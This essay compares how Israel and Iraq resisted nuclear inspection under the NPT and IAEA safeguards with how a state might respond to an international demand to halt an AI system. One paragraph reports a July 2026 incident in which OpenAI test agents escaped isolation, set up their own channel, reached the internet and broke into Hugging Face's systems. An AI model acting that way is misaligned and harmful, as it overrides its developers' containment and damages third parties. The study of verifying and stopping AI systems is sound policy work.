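# How States Have Resisted Nuclear Inspection, and What This Suggests About Demands to Halt an AI System

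## What nuclear inspectors may ask, and what a demand to halt an AI system would ask

Since the 1960s, Israel, Iraq, North Korea and Iran have each resisted outside demands to open or stop a nuclear program. Israel would neither confirm nor deny what it had, Iraq hid its work, North Korea left the treaty that gave inspectors their rights, and Iran cooperated in part and late. These cases are the nearest precedent for how a state would respond if others told it to shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system that it regards as a national-security asset. No state has yet faced an internationally verified demand of that kind, so the nuclear record can only suggest an answer.

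### The treaty and the declaration

The main rule is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept inspection (Article III). In exchange, it keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV), and all parties, including the five, agree to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament (Article VI). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that are not barred from acquiring nuclear weapons by a treaty of this type: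 these five and five others, including Israel, that are outside the NPT.

Article IV makes the inspectors' job hard. Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, the fissile isotope. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90% for a typical weapon, and the same kind of plant can do both. A state may lawfully own such a plant as long as it doesn't use it to make a bomb, so inspectors have to track the material.

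The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does that work through accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's model for its agreements with NPT states. Safeguards start from the state's declaration of all the nuclear material it must place under them, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also provides design information on its facilities and keeps records for each "material balance area", a zone drawn so that staff can measure the material entering and leaving it. Inspectors make ad hoc visits to check the first report, and routine visits to compare later reports with the state's records and take their own measurements. If the agency judges the state's information inadequate,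 it can seek a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspections don't cover.

The limits on inspectors are as detailed as their powers. On a routine visit they may enter only agreed "strategic points". They give a week's notice at most sites, or 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium above 5% enrichment, though they may make some visits unannounced. The limit for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. A state can object to individual inspectors. It can also take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion, without disclosing anything classified. Even in a special inspection, inspectors get extra access only "in agreement with the State".

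Inspections that rely on states' declarations are weakest at finding undeclared sites. Baker finds that the IAEA repeatedly missed such sites under the standard agreement, although the weapon programs behind them were all discovered, or ended, before they produced a weapon. The discovery of Iraq's hidden program led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. This allows the IAEA to draw a broader conclusion about some states. For 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported, the agency could conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with the protocol. For the 31 states that had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

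### Why inspectors count

At any plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, the recorded and measured amounts will differ slightly, because some material sticks in pipes and every instrument has some error. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", and it needs a rule for when the difference matters.

The IAEA's rule is based on the significant quantity, which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". For highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more), this is 25 kg of U-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses, which are the smallest amounts that will sustain a chain reaction.

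An alarm is of little use if it sounds after the bomb exists, and so the agency also estimated how long a state with every other component ready would take to turn each material into weapon parts. In the 2001 edition of the glossary the IAEA matched its detection goals to those estimates:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert to weapon parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
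| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg U-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 75 kg U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency now tailors the frequency of inspections to each state, but the reasoning is the same. It never promised certain detection. For sampling plans, the 2001 glossary defines a "high" detection probability as 90% and a "low" one as 20%. The purpose stated in INFCIRC/153 is timely detection, and deterrence through the risk of detection.

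### From a doubt to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens when a state's figures or explanations are unsatisfactory. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for materials back, and have the state's membership privileges suspended. Sanctions and force are left to the Security Council, whose five veto-holding members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

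Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board may act when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons, so it does not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces the wording to negotiators who thought that proof of diversion would seldom be available. Carlson puts the working standard at the balance of probabilities, and argues that a state which blocks inspection, such as by refusing a special inspection, has already committed a material breach, whatever it may be hiding. That is a strong reading, and a sensible one, since otherwise a state could defend itself by keeping inspectors out. But Carlson also points out that states have never agreed definitions of "diversion" or "non-compliance", which leaves the Board considerable discretion. It reported six states between 1991 and 2011 (Iraq, Romania,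 North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), but did not find South Korea in 2004 or Egypt soon afterwards non-compliant, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities.

How quickly the Board acts is also political. In Carlson's reading, the Board must report any finding of non-compliance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the Board's finding, its call for a remedy and its report as steps that it may take together or one after another. In the latest case, that of Iran, the finding and the decision to report it came almost 15 months apart. The Board adopted the finding on 12 June 2025. The text it had considered, quoted by PBS, cited both Iran's failures to cooperate and the agency's own "inability" to give assurance that the program was peaceful. Reporting Iran to the Security Council required a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN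 Security Council* explains, and the Board did not pass one until 9 September 2026. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, call it the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. According to diplomats who spoke to Al-Monitor (2026), two of the three opponents were Russia and China, which can veto any action the Security Council might take in response.

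A state also has the right to leave the NPT, under Article X, if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. The article does not require anyone else to approve its reasons. Its safeguards agreement then ends too, because an INFCIRC/153 agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the treaty. A state that stays in the treaty cannot lawfully pause its safeguards. Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the Board in November 2025 that Iran's agreement "cannot be suspended under any circumstances" (UK government, 2025).

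### The parts of a halt demand

Routine safeguards do not require a state to stop its nuclear activities. Inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, and INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development. A halt demand would go further. Here, the term means a demand by other states or an international body that a state stop running or training a named AI system and let others check that it has stopped. A full halt demand has four parts, which differ greatly in difficulty.

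The first is to stop training, the process in which thousands of specialized chips process vast amounts of data to produce a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading model requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site that large is hard to overlook, and it has few possible suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled good in the nuclear trade. Of the four parts, this one looks most like a nuclear inspection.

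Barnett estimates that a model trained on 100,000 chips can then run on only a few, so stopping a system from *running* is a different problem from stopping its training. As a last resort, Barnett suggests, a state could power off its chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, though this would halt everything else those chips were doing. Stopping the model may also not stop the processes it has started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) warns that when AI agents act on their own through software tools, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Existing law gives little help. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping in seven. None gave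 a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

The state would also have to account for every copy of the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Barnett puts the largest models with public weights at about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by checking a store against its records, but this method doesn't work for weights because copying a file leaves the original in place. Barnett concludes that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted all copies even if it had. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a partial solution in which the weights never leave a secured and closely monitored data center, but this would have to begin before anyone had made a copy outside.

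The last part of a demand to halt an AI system would be to let others verify the other three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explores how inspectors might check large-scale training and running of AI systems without learning company or state secrets. Treaties have also been drafted, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training above a set amount of computation. None is in force, so no state has to submit an initial report on its AI systems, and no agency has inspectors to send.

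Other states would most likely make such a demand because they suspected that a system was pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Perez describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing, and meant to keep apart, set up their own message board and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them broke into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff and software stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. If the target had been a foreign ministry, that government would have had an obvious reason to ask OpenAI to shut the agents down, and little reason to take OpenAI's word that it had done so.

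The owner would have reasons to refuse. The system may do military work, or share chips with systems that do, and Barnett expects states to resist any count of the chips in sensitive military data centers. Baker takes seriously the fear that inspectors might be spies or saboteurs, but adds that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A state that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals, some of which may be making the demand.

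### Four ways to resist

*Delay* means accepting a demand in principle while postponing or narrowing the access that would satisfy it, or asking for something in return. INFCIRC/153 gives a state many ways to delay. The state can object to inspectors, consult over whether a special inspection is needed, and claim the "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance that paragraph 19 grants before the Board acts.

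*Concealment* means hiding the activity, or evidence of it, while claiming to comply. The IAEA's glossaries list the standard methods, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant during the inspection.

*Withdrawal* means leaving the agreement that the demand is based on, as Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits. States cannot yet do this for AI because no such agreement exists.

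*Non-acknowledgement* means neither confirming nor denying that the thing in question exists. An NPT party can hardly keep this up, because its first duty under safeguards is to declare its nuclear material. A state outside the treaty can, and so can any state asked about an AI system, because no comparable treaty covers AI.

A government may use several of these tactics, together or in turn, and they can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. The IAEA counts obstacles to inspectors' access as a method of concealment, but an inspector waiting at a gate cannot know whether the hosts are bargaining or removing evidence. In November 2003, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution on Iran, the American ambassador to the agency, Kenneth Brill, accused Iran of "denial, delay and deception" (PBS, 2003). Iran's foreign ministry said the same resolution proved the country's transparency.

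## Israel from 1958: limited visits and no acknowledgement

Israel began building its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, about ten years before the NPT opened for signature. It has never joined the treaty, and its case never went from IAEA inspectors to the Security Council. Almost all the pressure to open Dimona came from the United States, a friendly government. Israel responded with concealment and delay through the 1960s, then settled on non-acknowledgement in 1969, when the United States agreed to stop asking.

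### The "textile plant"

In 1955 the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, ordered a secret study of whether Israel could build the means to make nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, director general of the defense ministry, who wanted a foreign supplier to provide the whole package. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), Israel first asked the United States for a reactor but gave up when the Americans insisted on strict safeguards. (Avner Cohen is a historian of the Israeli program, and William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents.) France was more willing, especially after the Suez campaign of 1956, when it fought alongside Israel against Egypt. In October 1957 France agreed to supply a large plutonium-producing reactor comparable to its own at Marcoule. Norway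 sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. In return, Israel promised to use the water only for peaceful purposes and gave Norway a right of inspection.

A reactor makes plutonium inside its fuel, and a chemical plant must separate it from the fuel before anyone can use it in a bomb. The French deal included such a plant, with six stories, all underground. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call it a secret within a secret, and very few people in either country knew of it.

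American diplomats first heard of the reactor in the summer of 1960, from a US contractor. That September the ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near the site in a helicopter and asked what it was. Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, told him it was a textile plant. Cohen explained 55 years later that he had made this up on the spot. Other visitors heard that it was a weather station or a center for metallurgy. By 8 December US intelligence had concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the project, and newspapers reported the story within days.

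Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on 21 December that the reactor was "exclusively for peaceful purposes". In January he told Reid that Israel had no plans to produce nuclear weapons, and that as far as he knew the plutonium had to go back to the country that supplied the uranium. He would accept visitors from friendly powers, but not IAEA inspection of Dimona "until all reactors are treated as equals". The outgoing Eisenhower administration doubted much of this and considered withholding economic aid, but apparently never did. Cohen and Burr think the project might not have survived if Washington had found it a year or two earlier, while France and Norway could still have backed out.

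### Kennedy's letters

President John F. Kennedy took office that month and pressed for the promised visit. Israel delayed it through the spring, citing a political crisis at home and then the Passover holiday. Ben-Gurion agreed after intermediaries persuaded him that the visit was a condition for meeting Kennedy, according to the National Security Archive's *The First American Visit to Dimona*. Two American scientists visited the reactor on 20 May 1961 and reported that it was peaceful, as Israel had described it. The two leaders met ten days later and discussed the reactor for at most fifteen minutes.

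A second visit, in September 1962, lasted 45 minutes. In January 1963, US intelligence estimated that Dimona, running at full capacity, could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Kennedy now demanded two visits a year because, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*, a reactor making plutonium for weapons burns a load of fuel in about six months, while peaceful use would take about two years. If the Americans came only once a year, Israel could irradiate and remove a whole load between visits.

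The letters that followed, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published in full, show how a small state can wear down a large one without refusing it anything. In his first reply, in late April 1963, Ben-Gurion ignored Dimona and asked for a joint American and Soviet guarantee of borders in the Middle East. In his second, which was nine pages long, he compared Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to Hitler. Kennedy answered that American support for Israel would be "seriously jeopardized" if the United States could not get reliable information about Israel's nuclear work. Ben-Gurion then offered visits like the earlier ones, but not until the reactor started up. In his next letter, Kennedy set a schedule of one visit that summer, another in June 1964 and one every six months after that. Ben-Gurion resigned on 16 June, before the ambassador could deliver the letter.

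Kennedy sent almost the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, in early July. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* points out that this was an extraordinary demand, since the United States had not helped to build Dimona and Israel had broken no law or agreement. Eshkol took about seven weeks to reply. He agreed to a visit at the end of the year, before the reactor started, but did not commit to two visits a year. Kennedy's advisers suggested answering as though Eshkol had agreed to everything, and Kennedy wrote back welcoming "regular visits". In practice, the Americans visited once a year from 1964 to 1969.

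### What the inspectors saw

The table compares the inspectors' findings with what Israel was doing at the time, mostly as Cohen and Burr later reconstructed it. The publicly available pages of the record are more detailed for some years than for others.

| Visit to Dimona | Team and time on site | What the team reported | What later evidence indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 1961 | Two scientists, one Saturday | A peaceful reactor, as Israel had described it | The French design already included the separation plant |
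| September 1962 | 45 minutes | Too short to settle anything | Construction continued |
| 18 January 1964 | Three inspectors, one Saturday | No sign of weapons work; hosts said that the reactor had started on 26 December | Israel's atomic energy commission now dates the start to July 1963 |
| 30 January 1965 | Three inspectors, 10½ hours on a Saturday | No near-term possibility of a weapons program | Israel finished the separation plant in about 1965 |
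| 2 April 1966 | Three inspectors, nearly 11 hours on a Saturday | No evidence of weapons work | Israel began making weapons-grade plutonium that year |
| April 1967 | Not stated | No separation plant, finished or under construction | Israel assembled two or three devices about a month later |
| July 1969 | Not stated | Restrictions prevented a full examination | Israel already had nuclear devices |

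Israel set the terms of these visits. Brown (1965), an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described that year's visit in a report to Congress. The team asked to start at Dimona on a Friday afternoon, but its escort expected difficulty because too many people would still be at work, so the visit took place on the sabbath. The hosts took away the inspectors' cameras. The hosts' schedule left out two of the uranium plants and allowed an hour and a half for lunch, but the inspectors got both plants put back and cut lunch to half an hour. When they asked about uranium that Israel had bought abroad, the hosts said the question was "outside the scope of this visit". The team still thought it had seen enough to judge the site.

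The evening before, someone telephoned the team's Israeli host to warn that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was staying at the same hotel with two reporters. The host was relieved to hear that none of the inspectors knew him. Kissinger had concluded from his trip that Israel had already begun a program to build nuclear weapons, and he told American diplomats so before leaving, as Cohen and Burr (2021) recount in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*.

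In 1966 the inspectors tried to account for Dimona's uranium, much as the IAEA would, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) gives their figures. Israeli records listed 40.96 tonnes received, and the inspectors traced 40.98 tonnes, partly by counting and partly from the records. The reactor had apparently run at 7.8% of its capacity over the past year. The room once intended for a small separation plant held air filters. The inspectors wrote that their hosts might have deceived them, but thought this unlikely.

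Its main reservation, a sound one, concerned the 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Israel had bought from Argentina. Nobody at Dimona would admit to knowing where it was, and the inspectors warned that Israel could run it through the reactor between visits without their noticing. Even a near-perfect balance of the recorded uranium would not reveal uranium that was never recorded. In its covering letter, the commission allowed a "bare possibility" that Israel had made about 3 kg of plutonium since the last visit, which is less than half of what the IAEA now counts as a significant quantity.

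Cohen and Burr write that Israel was reprocessing the reactor's fuel every six months, the interval at which Kennedy had wanted visits. More frequent visits might have caught the missing fuel, even if they never found the plant where it was reprocessed. Staff at Dimona spent weeks before each visit disguising parts of the site and rehearsing a story about training and research. They kept this up even after a serious leak in February 1967, when several Israeli sources told the US embassy that a separation plant at Dimona was finished or nearly so, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb, according to Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*. State Department analysts urged the next team to look into it, but in April that team reported that no such plant existed.

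Israel's success was only partly due to its own skill. An American intelligence committee had concluded in December 1960 that the project included a separation plant, yet later estimates treated the question as open. The inspectors of 1964 warned that even a much more intrusive visit "would not prove" that Dimona was peaceful. Reassuring reports were also useful to Washington, which passed on assurances to Arab governments to calm them. The 1969 team complained that its own government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

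### What "introduce" meant

Israel's public formula dates from April 1963, when Kennedy unexpectedly questioned Peres at the White House. Peres replied that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons to the region, "and certainly we will not be the first". He later said that he had improvised because he wanted neither to reveal a secret nor to lie outright. One of Kennedy's advisers took the reply as a much broader promise that Israel would do nothing in the nuclear field unless its neighbors did.

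The difference became important in November 1968, when Israel was buying F-4 Phantom jets and the Pentagon's negotiator, Paul Warnke, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. According to Cohen and Burr's *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006), Warnke thought a weapon was introduced once it was physically present, while Rabin thought it also had to be tested and declared. Warnke then wrote in a letter that the United States would count "physical possession and control" of nuclear arms as introduction (Jewish Virtual Library, *Lyndon Johnson Administration*). Israel still got the jets. In July 1969, Kissinger, by then national security adviser, told President Richard Nixon in a memo quoted by the Israeli news site Ynet that the Israelis plainly believed they could possess nuclear weapons as long as they did not test, deploy or publicize them.

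Nixon's officials disagreed about what to do. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, warned that failing to act would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". He and others wanted to hold back the Phantoms, but Nixon refused, leaving them nothing to bargain with. On 29 July 1969 they still asked Rabin for Israel to sign the NPT, give assurances about its missiles, and confirm that "not introduce" meant "not possess", a request recorded in the State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969).

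Rabin left the matter for Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, who met on 26 September. No written record of their conversation is available. From later documents, the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare one or let one become visible, and that Nixon stopped pressuring Israel in return. In October Rabin answered that Israel would not become a nuclear power. Kissinger liked this answer because it let the administration state for the record that Israel would remain a non-nuclear state as the NPT defines one. A state with an untested bomb in storage could meet that definition, though it would not comply with the treaty's ban on making nuclear weapons.

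In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them. In June one of those officials was still trying to schedule the next visit.

### Why the policy lasted

Israel never joined the NPT, so the IAEA's Board had no breach to report. The agency safeguards the small American-built reactor at Soreq but has never inspected Dimona. Israel had given promises of peaceful use to Norway, France and the United States, but none of the three was eager to say publicly that Israel had broken them. Norway had kept its sale secret, and the sale did not become public until the late 1970s.

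American silence did more to protect the Israeli program. In a 1969 document from another National Security Archive collection, Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". If Washington admitted that Israel had the bomb, Arab governments would want one too, or would turn to Moscow for protection, and Americans would ask why their government had allowed it. So when a congressman asked about the program in 1975, the State Department would not confirm that Israel had the bomb, though US intelligence firmly believed it did. As of February 2025, according to Cohen and Burr, no American president had acknowledged the weapons or the deal that protected them.

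Israel never wanted complete secrecy, which would seem to make a weapon a poor deterrent. In May 1963 Ben-Gurion told the American ambassador that it was better for the Arab governments to be "worried rather than reassured". That August Eshkol asked the Americans not to tell Nasser about their visits. The ambassador pointed out that a frightened Egypt might attack first. By 1966 the danger seemed real enough that Dimona had two military posts and a triple fence, partly electrified at a lethal voltage, and Israel was asking France to take away the spent fuel in case of bombing.

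Israel's case for having nuclear weapons was that nobody else would guarantee its survival. Ben-Gurion wrote to Kennedy that Arab leaders were capable of following the Nazi example. He asked for a security treaty, but Kennedy refused because it would have damaged American relations with the Arab states. Robert Komer, one of Kennedy's advisers, expected Israel to go ahead with nuclear weapons unless it got such a guarantee. A guarantee might not have stopped it, since Ben-Gurion also said that no alliance could replace Israel's own strength. In a 1969 memo quoted in the History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, Kissinger called the Israelis "one of the few peoples whose survival is genuinely threatened" and concluded that they were therefore among the most likely to use nuclear weapons.

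Israel faced few consequences for all this. No loss of American aid or aircraft can be traced to Dimona. Cohen and Burr identify one lasting drawback, which is that a government can hardly trade away something it will not admit to having, or win concessions for it.

### Vanunu, the IAEA votes and the double standard

Israel would not say whether Mordechai Vanunu's account of the underground plant at Dimona was true, even after jailing him for revealing it. Vanunu, a former technician there, gave photographs and a detailed account to the *Sunday Times* of London, which published them in October 1986. Israeli agents had already lured him to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. French officials then admitted that France had supplied the separation plant, as Cohen and Burr note.

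Arab states took the matter to the IAEA's General Conference, where every member has a vote. In September 2009 the conference voted 49 to 45 for a resolution expressing concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities and calling on Israel to join the NPT and put all its facilities under safeguards. The resolution was not binding. A similar one failed 51 to 46 in 2010, after the United States lobbied against it, and the Arab states lost by wider margins in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

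The Arab states' complaint that they had accepted limits their strongest neighbor escaped is an old one. According to a White House memo from about the spring of 1969, reported by Israel National News, every Arab country except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed the NPT, while Israel had not. Israel had earlier made a similar argument itself. Eshkol asked in 1963 whether the Americans also meant to inspect India, and Ben-Gurion asked about Egypt. American diplomats felt awkward as early as January 1961, because they were telling the IAEA's members that a government's word was not enough while Israel was offering Washington little else. The Soviet delegate, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked that he had lain awake worrying about the Israeli reactor.

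Iran objects more strongly, since it is a party to the NPT whose sites inspectors have visited for decades, and Israel bombed some of those sites in June 2025. The objection is weak in law, because Israel never made the promise that Iran made, but it is hard to answer as an account of the incentives. A government that joined the treaty accepted inspectors and risked referral to the Security Council, as Iran found in 2006 and again in 2026. Israel stayed out of the treaty, had a powerful ally, and still has not confirmed or denied that it has nuclear weapons. It has also enforced the rules itself, as in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, a member of the NPT.

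## Iraq, 1981 to 2003: a hidden program, then disarmament that was not believed

Iraq, unlike Israel, agreed to join the NPT, put its reactors under safeguards and let IAEA inspectors count its fuel. Israel still bombed Iraq's largest reactor on 7 June 1981. Over the next ten years Iraq built an enrichment program that the inspectors never saw. It lost most of that program in the 1991 Gulf War and gave up the rest, but it had lied so often that Washington did not believe it had disarmed. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

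### After Osirak

The bombed reactor, Osirak, was one of two that France had supplied to Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center near Baghdad. Israel had some grounds for suspicion. Pauly (2025) notes in *Sanctions with Inspectors* that Iraq had first asked France for a type of power reactor well suited to making plutonium, and had asked Italy for a reprocessing plant before settling for laboratories. In late 1979, a few months after Saddam Hussein became president, the director at Tuwaitha told senior scientists that Saddam wanted the program to take a more "strategic" direction, which they understood to mean weapons.

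The raid probably did not slow Iraq down. It closed off a route to plutonium that depended on a safeguarded reactor and French suppliers. Until then Iraq had explored the idea of a bomb without a definite plan. After the raid, according to Pauly, the scientists drew up a concrete one, and Saddam told them to avoid any foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, also found that the loss of the reactor had pushed Iraq into enriching uranium in secret (CIA 2004). A new office for this work opened in January 1982 with no more than several hundred staff, and by 1991 the program employed several thousand.

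### Electromagnetic separation

Iraq studied nearly every known way to enrich uranium and made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, one of the oldest. The United States had used this method to make material for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped it after the war because it was slow and needed enormous amounts of electricity.

The machine vaporizes a uranium compound and strips an electron from each atom to make ions. An electric field accelerates the ions into a vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet, which bends their path into a circle. For ions of the same charge and energy, the radius of the circle is proportional to the square root of the mass. U-238 is about 1.3% heavier than U-235, so its circle is about 0.6% wider. If the radius is one meter, the two isotopes land about 13 millimeters apart after half a turn, and separate pockets collect them. A perfect machine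 with a one-ampere beam would collect only about 1.5 grams of U-235 a day. A hundred of them would need five and a half months to collect 25 kg, the amount the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

The method suited a country trying to avoid notice. It relies more on magnets, vacuum chambers and power supplies than on specialized nuclear imports, and few people were looking for a technique that everyone else had abandoned. Iraq first separated isotopes this way in January 1986. It began building a large plant at Tarmiya in late 1987 and a complex at Al Atheer, where it meant to develop and assemble weapons, in August 1988. It also worked on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. That work went slowly until German engineers arrived in August 1988 with European designs, which the Iraqis immediately copied.

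All this time IAEA inspectors were visiting Tuwaitha and confirming that the declared fuel was where the records said it should be. But the uranium in the separators had never been declared. According to the CIA's Survey Group report, Iraq bought large quantities of uranium abroad between 1979 and 1982 and declared only some of it to the IAEA. Routine inspections covered only agreed points, and Iraq was developing the separators in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA learned after the war that Iraq had also extracted about five grams of plutonium in the site's radiochemical laboratory, from material irradiated in one of its reactors. This was far too little for a weapon, but Iraq had extracted it at the most closely inspected site in the country.

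Mohamed ElBaradei, who later became the agency's director general, compared the agency in those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Intelligence agencies had not done much better. Pauly writes that Israel, which had watched Iraq's nuclear work since at least 1974, first heard of the secret enrichment program in 1989, and that its extent surprised the United States after the war.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, ordered a crash program to build a bomb within six months. The Tarmiya plant could not produce the material in time, so Iraq planned to take the enriched reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting, recover the uranium, and enrich some of it further in a set of 50 centrifuges. This would have given Iraq enough for one weapon. Inspectors could have caught the diversion, but only at their next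 count, and Iraq hoped to have a bomb soon after that. The plan was unlikely to succeed. The Survey Group found that Iraq had only one centrifuge running, on a test stand, and serious problems with recovering the uranium and designing the weapon.

American bombing, which began on 17 January 1991, ended the plan. It wrecked Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, but not the centrifuge sites at Rashdiya and Al Furat, because nobody outside Iraq knew they existed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, two historians of the program whom Pauly cites, think Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait.

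### The convoy and the car park

The ceasefire gave inspectors rights that no safeguards agreement contains. Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would deal with everything except the nuclear program, which went to an IAEA Action Team. Inspectors could go to places Iraq had not declared. Economic sanctions, in force since the invasion of Kuwait, would continue until the Council was satisfied. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, points out that the resolution made Iraq the only country forbidden to possess any separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

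In August, Resolution 707 went further and required Iraq to "halt all nuclear activities of any kind", except for the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry (quoted in Klement 1997). This is the closest precedent in the nuclear record for a demand to halt an AI system. The Security Council imposed it on Iraq soon after the country had lost the Gulf War.

Iraq's first declaration, on 27 April, listed little beyond what it had already told the IAEA. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists, it covered the known nuclear material, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, and a uranium extraction plant at Al Qaim. It left out every enrichment and weapons site. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) reports that the first inspectors, 34 people from 20 countries,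 arrived on 15 May. At the end of that month, Kamel ordered his staff to collect and hide all documents and equipment that might show a violation of the NPT. Crews buried most of the separation equipment, dug it up again, and drove it from site to site.

American photographs showed some of it at an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, and Washington told the inspectors. Iraqi officials refused them entry on 23 and 25 June, according to the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections*. At one point the inspectors had to move aside so that heavy lifting equipment could drive in. Iraq let them in on 26 June, after it had emptied the site. The Security Council met that evening. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), the French delegate complained of four lost days in which Iraq could have removed the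 evidence, and the British delegate said that a religious holiday had not seemed to slow the removal crews.

The inspectors found the equipment within days, at another military camp near Falluja. Guards held part of the team at the front gate while a convoy tried to leave at the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. There was then little point in denying that the equipment existed, and on 7 July Iraq declared its electromagnetic program. Later that year it handed over large quantities of equipment for destruction.

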